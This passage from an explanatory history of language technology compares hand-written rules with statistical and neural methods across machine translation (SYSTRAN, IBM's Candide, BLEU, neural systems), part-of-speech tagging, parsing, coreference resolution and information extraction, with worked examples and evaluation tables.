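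Scores are much lower on a harder test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 items covering 21 visual abilities. Before OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra was added, eight models all failed the same 16 percent of the items in each of three runs, and for counting the figure was 61.8 percent. GPT-6-Astra then took first place outright in 11 of the abilities. Even so, the best score by any model was 45.3 percent for reading text in pictures.

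Counting seems suited to explicit symbols, since a program that holds a list of separate objects, as Roberts's did, can count them without error once it has separated them. In 16 percent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the relevant object was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, like keys bunched on a ring. A program that finds objects by tracing their edges would have trouble with the same pictures.

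## Machine translation: rules, statistics and neural networks

A French sentence has many acceptable English translations, and two good translators will seldom choose the same one, whereas a speech recording has essentially one correct transcript. Researchers therefore compare translation systems using human judges or formulas designed to approximate their judgments, and the ranking of rule-based and statistical systems has sometimes changed with the measure used.

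### The ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine." *How Does Systran Translate?* (Pigott, 1981) reports that American agencies then spent some $20 million on a Russian-English system at Georgetown. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, reported on the results of such work. Pierce attacked speech recognition research three years later.

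*The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the National Academies' report, prints four systems' translations of a Russian article about space biology. Two systems gave both meanings of an ambiguous word, so a list of seeds included "onion/bow". Another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". In a reading test on physics texts, readers of raw machine output were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editors could correct the output, but when Georgetown tried this in 1962, the edited translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary ones.

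In 1966, the committee concluded that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text. It was judging cost and usefulness at a time when every system relied on hand-written dictionaries and rules. It favoured further research for the sake of science, but American funding for the Georgetown project stopped.

### One sentence through SYSTRAN

Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, continued the work commercially and built SYSTRAN. The US Air Force began using its Russian-English version in 1970, and the European Commission later bought the English-French version. SYSTRAN is a *transfer* system, which analyses the source sentence, replaces its words and structures with equivalents in the target language, and then generates a grammatical sentence.

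*Systran Machine Translation Processing as an Example of Natural Language Understanding* (Pigott, 1987) follows an 86-word English sentence through these stages. One of its clauses is "Systran has already met the five basic criteria".

The program begins its analysis with the dictionary. Of the 86 words, 35 could be more than one part of speech, and "met" could be a past tense or a participle. The program resolves these ambiguities by checking the neighbouring words. It then divides the sentence into clauses and links the words within each one, marking "has" as an auxiliary of "met" and attaching "basic", "five" and "the" to "criteria".

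In the transfer stage, the default translation of "meet" is *rencontrer*, which is right for meeting a friend but not for meeting criteria. A dictionary rule changes the translation to *répondre à* when the object of "meet" is "criteria". The program can apply this rule only because the analysis stage has already identified the object. The generation stage then supplies the endings, contractions and French word order.

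| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| English | Systran has already met the five basic criteria |
| French words chosen | Systran déjà répondre à le cinq de base critère |
| Final French | Systran a déjà répondu aux cinq critères de base |

Some rules use crude information about meaning. The full sentence lists several users, among them the Commission of the European Communities and the Xerox Corporation. Grammar alone would allow the reading "Commission of the Xerox Corporation". SYSTRAN avoids this reading because its dictionary marks the main nouns as organisations, so the program can recognise a list.

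SYSTRAN depended on a great deal of manual work. By Pigott's earlier account, the English-French version had 83 routines for choosing parts of speech and might run up to 900 tests on a single word. People had written about 70 dictionary entries for "in" alone. If the tests failed to settle a word's part of speech, the program chose the most frequent one, so SYSTRAN was rule-based but not logic-based. Treating "in order to" as a single unit nearly always helped, but it would ruin a sentence about points presented "in order to the members of the House". Pigott thought that nobody could predict such behaviour and that improvement came through trial and error.

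Pigott, who worked for the Commission, chose this example for a talk and conceded that not every sentence was translated this well. The example still shows that hand-written rules could handle long, ordinary prose.

### IBM's French experiment

IBM's speech group began working on translation in 1987. Jelinek recalls that the group wanted to translate into English so that its members could judge the results, and wanted a source language fairly close to English. French fit, and it came with a large body of data because the Canadian parliament publishes its debates, known as Hansards, in both languages.

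The group reused its noisy-channel formula from speech recognition. It treated a French sentence F as an English sentence E that had been garbled in transmission:

best E = the E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E)

The *translation model*, P(F | E), replaces the acoustic model and scores how well the French matches the English. The language model still scores how likely the English is, so the translation model doesn't have to model English grammar accurately. If "the black cat" and "the cat black" both match the French, the language model assigns the first a higher probability.

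The IBM group submitted its first results to Coling, a computational linguistics conference, in 1988. The anonymous reviewer replied that by 1950 researchers had universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The objection had little to do with IBM's results. Computers and text collections had grown enormously since 1950, so a failure then was weak evidence that the approach would fail in 1988.

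### Learning which words correspond

The Hansards show which sentences correspond, but nobody had marked which words do. A program could count how often "house" becomes *maison* if it had the links between words, and it could work out the links if it had those frequencies. IBM's Model 1, the simplest of its translation models, starts with neither and gradually improves its estimates of both.

Suppose the training text has only two sentence pairs: "the house" with *la maison*, and "the flower" with *la fleur*. At first, each English word produces each of the three French words with probability 1/3.

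In the first round, *la* in *la maison* is equally likely to come from "the" or "house", so the program counts half a link for each, and it does the same for every French word. Over the two pairs, the counts for "the" are 1 for *la*, 0.5 for *maison* and 0.5 for *fleur*. Dividing by the total of 2 gives new probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The counts for "house" are 0.5 for *la* and 0.5 for *maison*, so each has a probability of 0.50. *Model 1 EM example* notes that this round only counts which words occur together.

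The second round uses these new probabilities. The probability of producing *maison* is now 0.50 for "house" and 0.25 for "the", so "house" gets two-thirds of the link and "the" gets one-third. The counts for "the" become 1, 1/3 and 1/3, so the probability that it produces *la* rises to 1 / (5/3) = 0.60. The third round works the same way.

| Link | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
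| "the" → *la* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "the" → *maison* | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| "house" → *maison* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| "house" → *la* | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Because *la* appears in both pairs, it matches "the" better than "house", which leaves *maison* for "house". With more rounds, the probabilities of both correct links approach 1 in this small example. In real text, "the" has several translations, and the lecture slides *Word-Based Models* (2011) give probabilities of 0.453 for *la* and 0.334 for *le*.

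Model 1 ignores word order and would score *maison la* as highly as *la maison*. IBM's later models added probabilities for a word moving, disappearing or becoming several words, as "not" becomes *ne … pas*. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes how the group trained five models in turn, each starting from the values learned by the previous one. Model 1 came first because its training always reaches the best possible fit, whereas the others can get stuck at a worse one. Training used 2,205,733 sentence pairs and took the equivalent of ten days on fifteen workstations.

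The complete system, Candide, also used a good deal of linguistics. Without it, the program would have had to learn separately that *parle* goes with "speaks" and *parlent* with "speak". IBM therefore reduced French verbs to their infinitives with a tense marker, translated names and numbers by rule, and rearranged English to resemble French. "My aunt's pen" became roughly "pen 's my aunt", which lines up with *le stylo de ma tante*. By 1993 Candide was a hybrid with the same three stages as SYSTRAN, and the middle stage was mostly statistical.

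### The DARPA evaluations

From 1992, DARPA tested the translation systems it funded alongside commercial products. Besides Candide, it funded Pangloss, which relied on linguistic rules and stored knowledge, and Lingstat, which mixed statistics and rules. The three systems at first translated from different languages, so the most direct test of rules against statistics compared Candide with SYSTRAN's French-English version.

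The organisers first had to work out how to judge a translation. In 1992 they hired professionals to translate English articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, and had the systems translate the results back into English. According to White, O'Connell and O'Mara in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, they gave this up because nobody could tell a system's errors from changes the professional had introduced. The organisers also dropped a panel of expert translators, who were hard to recruit and struggled to agree.

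The 1993 test used 22 French texts, eight of them general news and fourteen about business mergers. White and O'Connell (1994), in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*, report that eleven native speakers of American English judged the output, and that no judge saw two versions of the same text. For *fluency*, they rated each sentence as English from 1 to 5, without seeing a correct translation. For *adequacy*, they compared the output with an expert translation divided into fragments, and rated from 1 to 5 how much of each fragment's meaning it conveyed. They also answered multiple-choice questions about the content. The organisers divided the average ratings by 5, so the lowest possible score for fluency or adequacy was 0.2. The 1992 scores come from applying the same methods to that year's output.

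| System | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 | Comprehension 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYSTRAN | .466 | .540 | .686 | .743 | .813 |
| Candide | .511 | .580 | .575 | .670 | .729 |

The statistical system, Candide, wrote somewhat more fluent English than the rule-based SYSTRAN in both years. SYSTRAN preserved more of the meaning (adequacy) in both years and led on comprehension in 1993. Novice human translators scored well above both systems, with .833 for fluency and .840 for adequacy.

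The training data may explain the pattern. IBM could improve Candide's English with any English text, and the paper *Candide*, by Della Pietra and Della Pietra, mentions adding 100 million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and a news agency. To link French and English, IBM relied mostly on parliamentary debates, a poor source of vocabulary about mergers. The share of new Hansard sentences of up to 15 words that Candide translated correctly rose from 45 percent in 1992 to 62 percent in 1993.

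The January 1994 round had thirty judges. Candide scored .524 for fluency and .638 for adequacy. These scores were lower than in 1993 because the organisers had changed the scale so that the lowest mark counted as 0. On the new scale, Candide's 1993 scores would have been about .475 and .588, so it had probably improved. A commercial product, Socatra's XLT, beat Candide on all three measures, with .554 for fluency, .786 for adequacy and .851 for comprehension.

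SYSTRAN's result in that round is unclear. White and colleagues write that it improved on every measure, but they also give it the lowest French-English comprehension score, .684, down from .813 the year before. The questions and texts were different, which could explain the lower score but not why they describe it as an improvement.

The next round, in August 1994, used 100 newspaper articles per language. White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, found Candide comparable to the mature commercial systems. White thought the clearest pattern across the series was that systems with the most "training" did best, whether people had spent years filling a dictionary or a program had processed millions of sentences. White asked how much of their success came from the method and how much from the amount of knowledge behind it. The tests could not separate the two, since SYSTRAN had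 many years' head start and Candide had the Hansards.

### Wilks's objection

In *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994), Yorick Wilks of the University of Sheffield argued for the symbolic side. He wrote that Candide had done better than many sceptics expected but "significantly worse" than SYSTRAN on texts for which neither system had been trained. The comparison is right about adequacy and comprehension but leaves out Candide's lead in fluency.

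Wilks's title refers to the folk tale in which a traveller makes soup from a stone, then persuades the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour. Wilks wrote that purely statistical translation had levelled off at about 40 percent of sentences translated acceptably, and that IBM then added morphology, word senses and intermediate structures from the symbolic tradition. He inferred that there was a limit to what statistics alone could achieve.

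In one of Wilks's examples, soldiers fire at some women and the speaker sees "several fall". A translator into Spanish has to choose between *varios* for men and *varias* for women, and Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method that would choose correctly. A trigram model can't, because "women" and "several" are too far apart to fit in a three-word sequence. Wilks considered longer sequences impractical. He also pointed out that few language pairs have anything like the Hansards, and that SYSTRAN already served those pairs well.

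Candide's history supports Wilks's view that linguistic preparation is valuable. His argument that statistical translation has a general ceiling is weaker, because it rests on the limits of trigrams and of 1994 computers. His point about the shortage of translated text has held up much better.

### Google, BLEU and the judges

After Candide, researchers moved from translating single words to translating short phrases. A phrase-based system can learn from examples that "met the criteria" translates as *répondu aux critères*. SYSTRAN's programmers had handled this by writing a rule for "meet".

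Google used SYSTRAN for most languages in its translation service until October 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system. The company had already come first in NIST's 2005 tests of Arabic-English and Chinese-English translation. Its engineers could use far more text than IBM had. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) described models of five-word sequences, which were longer than Wilks had thought practical. The researchers estimated these models from up to two trillion words, and translations kept improving as they added text.

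Faster progress also required a cheaper way to measure translation quality than using thirty judges. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM had proposed one in *BLEU* (2002). The measure compares a translation with one or more human translations. It calculates what share of the translation's single words also occur in a human translation, and does the same for its sequences of two, three and four words.

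BLEU = length penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The penalty applies only to output that is shorter than the human version. Suppose the human version is "the ministry has met all five criteria". A system that produces "the ministry has met all five critics" matches 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 quadruples. It scores 0.81, although the sentence is nonsense. Another system produces "the department satisfies each of the five criteria", which is a good translation. It scores zero because it matches only 3 of 8 words (the second "the" does not count, since the human version has only one), 1 of 7 pairs, and no triples or quadruples.

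Such accidents partly cancel out over a whole test set, and BLEU is useful for comparing two versions of the same system. It is less reliable for comparing systems of different kinds. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. In one of its two counterexamples, SYSTRAN compared much less favourably with statistical systems on BLEU than it did in the ratings of human judges.

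BLEU favours statistical systems partly because of their training data. A system trained on parliamentary debates tends to choose the wording that parliamentary translators choose, and the human translation used in the test often comes from the same translators. SYSTRAN's wording came from its dictionary instead. Builders of statistical systems also commonly tuned them to raise their BLEU scores.

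An annual contest for European languages showed the problem. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) describes 10 to 15 groups a year working with about 30 million words of training text, mainly on politics. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports on the 2006 round, which used both BLEU and human judgements of fluency and adequacy. SYSTRAN again did better in the human judgements than on BLEU, and its disadvantage was smaller on texts from outside the parliamentary training material. Rule-based products remained competitive in the contest's human judgements for several more years, particularly when translating into languages with many word endings, such as German and Russian.

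BLEU therefore made statistical systems appear to overtake rule-based ones earlier and more completely than they did. The shift to statistics was still real. Statistical systems improved whenever their builders found more text, and a group with the right data could build one for a new language pair in far less time than it had taken to write SYSTRAN's dictionaries.

### Neural translation

Neural networks quickly replaced phrase-based systems. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used an encoder and a decoder, as the most accurate speech recognisers now do, but their encoder reduced the whole source sentence to a single list of numbers. On a standard English-French test, the method scored 34.8 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system.

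Such a network estimates P(E | F) directly, without the noisy channel:

P(E | F) = P(e1 | F) × P(e2 | e1, F) × P(e3 | e1, e2, F) × …

Here e1, e2 and e3 are the successive words of the translation. The probability of each word depends on the whole source sentence and all the translated words before it, so the model is not limited to a three-word window.

A single list of numbers has limited room for the content of a long sentence. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) therefore describes a network that keeps a separate list for every source word. Before writing each word, the network gives every source word a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the lists in those proportions. This mechanism is called *attention*, and the weights resemble the fractional links of Model 1. When the network translated "European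 Economic Area" into *zone économique européenne*, its weights followed the reversed word order. The weights can also change with the context, unlike the links in Model 1. In Wilks's example, the network can use "women" when it chooses the Spanish for "several", however many words lie between them.

*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) reported that human judges had ranked Edinburgh's neural systems first or joint first in seven of eight translation directions, among entrants restricted to the official training data. Google moved its translation service to neural networks the same year. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the new system made 60 percent fewer errors on average than Google's phrase-based one. Google made this comparison itself, using isolated, simple sentences,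 so the gain on difficult text may have been smaller. SYSTRAN also released neural versions in 2016.

Neural translation needed even more data than statistical translation. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained English-Spanish systems on different amounts of text. With about 400,000 words, the neural system had a BLEU score of 1.6 and the phrase-based one 16.4. With almost 400 million words, the neural system scored 31.1 and the phrase-based one 28.4. When the neural system lacked data, it often wrote fluent sentences that had little to do with the source. Candide's translations had also been more fluent than adequate, though the gap was smaller.

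General-purpose language models have since overtaken many systems built only for translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) evaluated 60 systems on 30 language pairs, with people judging the translations for about half of the pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most of the pairs that people judged. The organisers chose difficult texts because the best systems made too few errors on ordinary ones to be told apart. Language models learn to translate mainly by predicting text in many languages, some of which includes translations, without being given grammar rules.

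### A grammar book as input

Language models can, however, read a grammar, so researchers can test whether stated rules help them translate. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, using Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. They gave language models material from a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. One of the researchers learned from the same material and took the same test.

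They scored the results with chrF, which resembles BLEU but counts matching sequences of characters and runs from 0 to 100.

| Translator | Kalamang to English | English to Kalamang |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model, 2023 | 44.7 | 45.8 |
| Person | 51.6 | 57.0 |

In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had. This looked like a success for explicit grammar, since the model appeared to be following a linguist's rules for a language that barely appeared in its training data.

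A grammar book explains rules and illustrates them with example sentences and their translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the explanations and examples separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples and that the explanations added little or nothing. The results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. The researchers also trained a small conventional translation model on the example sentences, and it did about as well as a language model given the whole book.

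Grammatical information did help the models judge whether a sentence was grammatical and label the parts of its words. A compact summary of the language's grammatical features gave the best results on these tasks. The models could therefore make some use of stated grammar, but it helped them little with translation. The experiments tested models from 2024 on a few languages, and a stronger model might make better use of the explanations. So far the results support IBM's 1987 choice to collect translated sentences before writing rules. They also support Wilks's warning, because Kalamang lacks translated sentences.

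### Where rules remain in use

Rule-based translation remains practical where translated text is scarce, or where two languages are so similar that a small set of rules covers most of the differences. It was also once well suited to narrow subjects. Pigott mentions that by 1980 a system called Meteo was translating Canadian weather forecasts between English and French.

The best-known current rule-based system is Apertium, a free system that began at the University of Alicante in Spain with closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan. It has the same three stages as SYSTRAN but analyses sentences much less deeply, because word order seldom changes between such languages. Wikipedia offers it among the tools for translating articles, and the Norwegian news agency NTB has used it to translate stories from Bokmål, the majority written standard, into Nynorsk, the minority one. Apertium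 runs on an ordinary computer, and an editor who finds a wrong word form can correct the dictionary entry instead of collecting new examples and retraining a network.

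## Grammar tasks, where hand-written rules sometimes won

SYSTRAN had to work out that "met" was a verb and "criteria" its object before it could translate "met the criteria". Researchers also study such steps as separate tasks, and three of them allow close comparisons of rules with statistics: labelling each word's part of speech, finding the phrases in a sentence, and deciding which expressions refer to the same thing. People mark the correct answers in advance, so there is less dispute over scores than in translation. Hand-written rules won a careful test of part-of-speech labelling but lost to a learned program at finding phrases. They came first in a contest on the third task, and learned systems later overtook them.

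### Labelling parts of speech

A *tagger* is a program that gives each word a label, or tag, for its part of speech. For example, "run" is a noun in "The run lasted thirty minutes" and a verb in "We run three miles every day". Both sentences come from Brill's *A Simple Rule-Based Part of Speech Tagger* (1992). According to Brill, two taggers with hand-written rules, from 1963 and 1971, made substantially more errors than the statistical taggers that followed.

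The usual statistical tagger was a hidden Markov model (HMM), as in speech recognition, but with tags as the hidden states and words as the output. It estimates its probabilities from text that people have tagged. For "the run lasted", they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Tag of "run" | Tag follows an article | Tag produces "run" | Past-tense verb comes next | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
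| Noun | 0.6 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.000024 |
| Verb | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.0000002 |

A verb is ten times as likely as a noun to be the word "run", but a noun is so much more likely given the neighbouring words that its product of probabilities is 120 times the verb's. Real taggers usually used the two preceding tags and searched for the best tag sequence for the whole sentence.

Brill, a graduate student at the University of Pennsylvania, built a tagger that learned if-then rules instead. It starts by giving each word its most frequent tag, so "run" becomes a verb in both sentences. This step alone mistagged about 7.9 percent of the words in a held-out part of the Brown Corpus, a 1.1-million-word collection of English text.

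The program then searches for rules that correct its mistakes. In one part of the corpus it had tagged 159 nouns as verbs. It tried rules built from a few templates. One rule changed "verb" to "noun" when either of the two preceding words was an article, which corrected 98 of these mistakes and caused 18 new ones. This rule corrects the tag of "run" in "the run lasted" but would wrongly change it in "the boys run". The program keeps the rule with the largest net gain, applies it and searches again.

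With 71 rules, the program's error rate was 5.1 percent. A statistical tagger that Brill built to Church's design, using the same samples, had an error rate of about 4.5 percent. Brill considered the two comparable, although the gap was roughly 300 words in a test of 55,000. The result shows that a short list of readable rules can hold nearly as much useful information as tens of thousands of lines of statistics, but it doesn't favor hand-written knowledge, because the program learned its rules from data.

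### Constraint Grammar against an HMM

Linguists wrote the rules of the English Constraint Grammar (EngCG) by hand. A large dictionary first lists every possible analysis of each word, about two on average. Rules called *constraints* then remove analyses that don't fit the context. A simplified constraint might remove the verb analyses of any word directly after an article. This leaves "run" as a noun in "the run lasted" and doesn't affect "the boys run". Other constraints can check words anywhere in the sentence. The 1997 version had 3,600 constraints, with the more reliable ones applied first and rough rules of thumb last. Some words may still have more than one analysis after all the constraints have been applied. David Waltz's program for interpreting line drawings also worked by removing impossible labels.

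EngCG's developers reported that it kept the correct analysis for about 99.7 percent of words, while statistical taggers usually got 95 to 97 percent right. Sceptics suspected that EngCG's tags were unusually easy to assign, that it looked accurate only because it left hard words undecided, or that its output had influenced the people who prepared the answer key. Church had argued that experts disagree about at least 3 percent of words, which would make a score above 97 percent meaningless.

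Samuelsson and Voutilainen (1997), in *Comparing a Linguistic and a Stochastic Tagger*, designed a test to answer these objections. They trained an HMM tagger on 357,000 words of the Brown Corpus marked with EngCG's own tags, and ran both programs on 55,000 words of new text. Two experts separately prepared the answer key without seeing either program's choices. They agreed on 99.3 percent of the analyses at first, and on all but 21 words after discussion. To compare the programs at the same level of remaining ambiguity, the researchers let the HMM tagger keep every tag with a probability above a threshold, and varied the threshold.

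| Tags left per word | Error, HMM tagger | Error, EngCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1.026 | 3.72% | 0.43% |
| 1.035 | 3.48% | 0.29% |
| 1.048 | 3.20% | 0.15% |
| 1.059 | 2.99% | 0.12% |
| 1.070 | 2.80% | 0.10% |

The HMM tagger made between 8.6 and 28 times as many errors as EngCG. It got 3.5 percent of words wrong on the Brown Corpus, which is typical for such taggers, so the tags were not unusually easy. The HMM tagger wasn't weak either. Voutilainen was the main author of this version of EngCG, but Samuelsson had worked on statistical tagging and had described the HMM tagger's smoothing method in an earlier paper.

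EngCG may still have had a small advantage because the experts chose from analyses supplied by its dictionary, though they were also told to look for its mistakes. The dictionary also helped EngCG with words missing from the HMM tagger's training text. These made up about a tenth of the test words and caused 2.0 percentage points of the HMM tagger's 4.7 percent error when it had to choose a single tag. But even if the HMM tagger had got all of them right, its error at 1.026 tags per word would have been at least 1.7 percent, about four times EngCG's. Much of the remaining gap probably arose because EngCG's constraints could use more of the sentence as context.

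In their comparison, Samuelsson and Voutilainen did not measure how much work each tagger required, and they conceded that statistical methods might reach 95 to 97 percent accuracy with less effort. EngCG also could not choose a single tag for every word by itself. With a parser, it had done so with 99.3 percent accuracy, but on different text.

### Hundreds of analyses for one sentence

*Parsing* means working out how the words of a sentence group into phrases. The sentence "The captain watched the ship in the harbour with a telescope" can be grouped in five ways. "In the harbour" can describe the ship or the watching, and "with a telescope" can describe the watching, the ship or the harbour. That makes six combinations, but one is ruled out because its phrases would cross. A third phrase of this kind raises the number of analyses to 14, a fourth to 42, and a sixth to 429. Words that can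 be either nouns or verbs, such as "ship", add more.

People hardly notice most of these readings. A grammar has to allow them all, because each follows a pattern that is correct in some other sentence. If the grammarian removes the pattern in which a telescope belongs to a ship, the grammar can no longer analyse "the ship with a red hull". A grammar that covers more sentences therefore tends to produce more wrong analyses of each one.

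In *Towards History-based Grammars* (1993), Black, Jelinek and colleagues at IBM tested a grammar that an expert had written for computer manuals. They report that the grammar's proposed analyses included the correct one for 90 percent of new sentences of 7 to 17 words. Each additional word multiplied the number of proposed analyses by 1.35. At that rate, a 12-word sentence has about 37 analyses, although the paper gives 23, and a 20-word sentence has about 400.

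The program then had to choose one analysis. IBM's existing method gave each grammar rule a probability and multiplied the probabilities of the rules used in an analysis. It treated "with a telescope" and "with a red hull" alike because both are the same kind of phrase. The new method made the probability of each rule depend on the surrounding structure and on the main words of the larger phrase, so it could learn that people often watch things with telescopes. It learned from a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structure people have marked.

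| Method of choosing among the grammar's analyses | Correct |
|---|---|
| A fixed probability for each rule | 59.8% |
| Main words and broad categories added | 66% |
| Main words and surrounding structure added | 74.6% |
| Highest possible score with this grammar | 90% |

All three methods used the expert's grammar, so comparing them did not test rules against statistics. Black and colleagues proposed that the grammarian make sure the right analysis is available and that a statistical model pick it out. The learned model closed about half the gap between the old method's score and the highest possible score.

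David Magerman, one of Black's colleagues on that paper, then removed the grammar. His parser SPATTER, described in *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* (1995), builds each analysis through a series of small decisions. After grouping "the ship", for example, it must decide whether these words begin a longer phrase, "the ship in the harbour", or form a separate part of the phrase describing what the captain did. A *decision tree*, a learned series of yes-or-no questions about nearby words and phrases, gives each option a probability. SPATTER searches for the analysis whose decision probabilities have the highest product.

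SPATTER learned from 30,800 sentences from computer manuals. On 1,473 new sentences, 76 percent of its analyses had no phrase that crossed a phrase in the answer key. IBM's parser, which used a grammar developed over ten years, scored 69 percent on the same sentences, a gap too large to be due to chance in a test of that size.

This measure is lenient, because a parser that marks only a few phrases is unlikely to cross any. SPATTER had also learned the annotators' habits from the treebank, though the grammarian had used marked sentences too. The losing parser also used probabilities, so the test compared a hand-written grammar plus statistics with statistics alone.

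The treebank came from the University of Lancaster, where, by Jelinek's account, local housewives led by a high-school dropout marked the sentences. A parser trained on their judgements about particular sentences did better than one built on the expert's general rules. Magerman also trained SPATTER on about 40,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. In new sentences of up to 40 words, it found and correctly labelled 84.0 percent of the phrases, and 84.5 percent of the phrases it proposed were correct. He gives no score for a hand-written grammar on that text.

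### Which expressions refer to the same thing

*Coreference resolution* means deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. *Stanford's Multi-Pass Sieve Coreference Resolution System at the CoNLL-2011 Shared Task* (Lee, Peirsman and colleagues, 2011) gives this example: "I voted for Nader because he was most aligned with my values," she said. Here "I", "my" and "she" refer to one person, and "Nader" and "he" refer to another.

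Stanford's program first collects every noun phrase, name and possessive pronoun as a candidate. It removes amounts of money, the empty "it" of "it is possible that", and a few other kinds. It then applies a list of hand-written rules, starting with those least likely to be wrong. In the example, an early rule identifies "she", the subject of "said", as the speaker and links it to "I" and "my". The next rules link identical expressions, then expressions that share a main word, but not pairs such as "Lebanon" and "southern Lebanon". The rules for pronouns come last. Another rule forbids linking "he" to "my", so "he" can't refer to the speaker, and the program links it to "Nader".

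The order of the rules matters because the program combines its information about linked expressions. Once a reliable rule has linked two expressions, a later, less reliable rule can use the gender and number of both.

The CoNLL-2011 contest scored each system by the average of three measures, on a scale from 0 to 100. When entrants could use only the supplied resources, Stanford came first with 57.8 points and the runner-up scored 56.0. Stanford also came first when entrants could add their own resources, with 58.3 points to the runner-up's 55.7. Most of the other entrants had trained statistical models on the contest's marked texts. Stanford's program also relied partly on learning, since it used trained programs to parse the sentences and find names.

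Adding knowledge did not always help. The speaker rule added almost two points to Stanford's score in development tests. But rules that used a dictionary database to link "Britain" with "country", or "plane" with "aircraft", lowered the score slightly, so the group left them out. BBN's speech researchers similarly found that their extra pronunciations did not help.

Learned systems then overtook the rules by a wide margin. Poot and van Cranenburgh (2020), in *A Benchmark of Rule-Based and Neural Coreference Resolution*, list these scores for English:

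| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's rules | 2011 | 58.3 |
| Learned linear model | 2012 | 58.7 |
| Rules combined with learning | 2017 | 63.2 |
| First end-to-end neural network | 2017 | 68.8 |
| Network pretrained on large amounts of text | 2019 | 79.6 |
| The same, recast as question answering | 2020 | 83.1 |

The figure for the rules is Stanford's 2011 result, whereas the others come from the 2012 contest's test set. *OntoGUM* (2021) also mixes test sets, comparing the 79.6 with 57.8, Stanford's other 2011 score for the rules. A change of test set could easily explain the 0.4-point difference in 2012, but not a difference of more than 20 points.

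The end-to-end networks evaluate every stretch of text up to a maximum length and learn both which stretches refer to something and which earlier stretch each belongs with. This removes the separate step of collecting candidates, which Lee and colleagues had identified as a weakness of their own design.

Poot and van Cranenburgh also ran a Dutch version of Stanford's rule-based system and an end-to-end neural network on the same Dutch texts.

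| Text | Training documents | Rules | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 23 | 69.86 | 63.55 |
| News and Wikipedia | 581 | 55.91 | 68.45 |

The network did worse than the rules where it had few examples and long documents, but the tests also differed in other ways. The novels' annotators made the answer key by correcting the rule-based program's output, so some of the program's choices probably remained in it. The test also included only five novels. On news, the answer key included many expressions that the rules were not designed to find, and the rules found only 65 percent of them. The rules did worse than the network there even with hand-corrected parses.

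Hand-written rules have not regained their lead since large language models arrived. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Le and Ritter in which language models, given only instructions, did worse than systems trained for the task but better than older rule-based ones. All nine entries in a 2025 contest, described in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025), learned from the official training data.

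### Rules in company products

Companies kept using rules for *information extraction*, the task of pulling names, dates or other facts out of text. A simple rule might mark any capitalised word after "Captain" as part of a person's name. *Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!* (Chiticariu, Li and Reiss, 2013) compared research papers from 2003 to 2012 with products on sale in 2013.

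| | Rules only | Both | Machine learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 research papers | 3.5% | 21% | 75% |
| 41 commercial products | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Products from large vendors | 67% | 17% | 17% |

They explain the contrast by the two groups' different measures of success. Researchers measure accuracy on a fixed test, but a company's definition of "product" or "revenue" may differ from its competitor's and change later. If a customer wants names without titles such as "Captain", a programmer can delete a few rules, whereas a learned system must be retrained. Errors were also easier to trace with rules, and many companies had no labelled examples to train a system on.

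Chiticariu and colleagues worked at IBM, which sold rule-based products. They classified the products in their survey from sales literature and analysts' reports, without testing them. The survey is evidence of what companies found practical, but it does not show which method was more accurate. The research figures may understate the use of rules, because some writers disguised their rules with terms such as "seed dictionaries".

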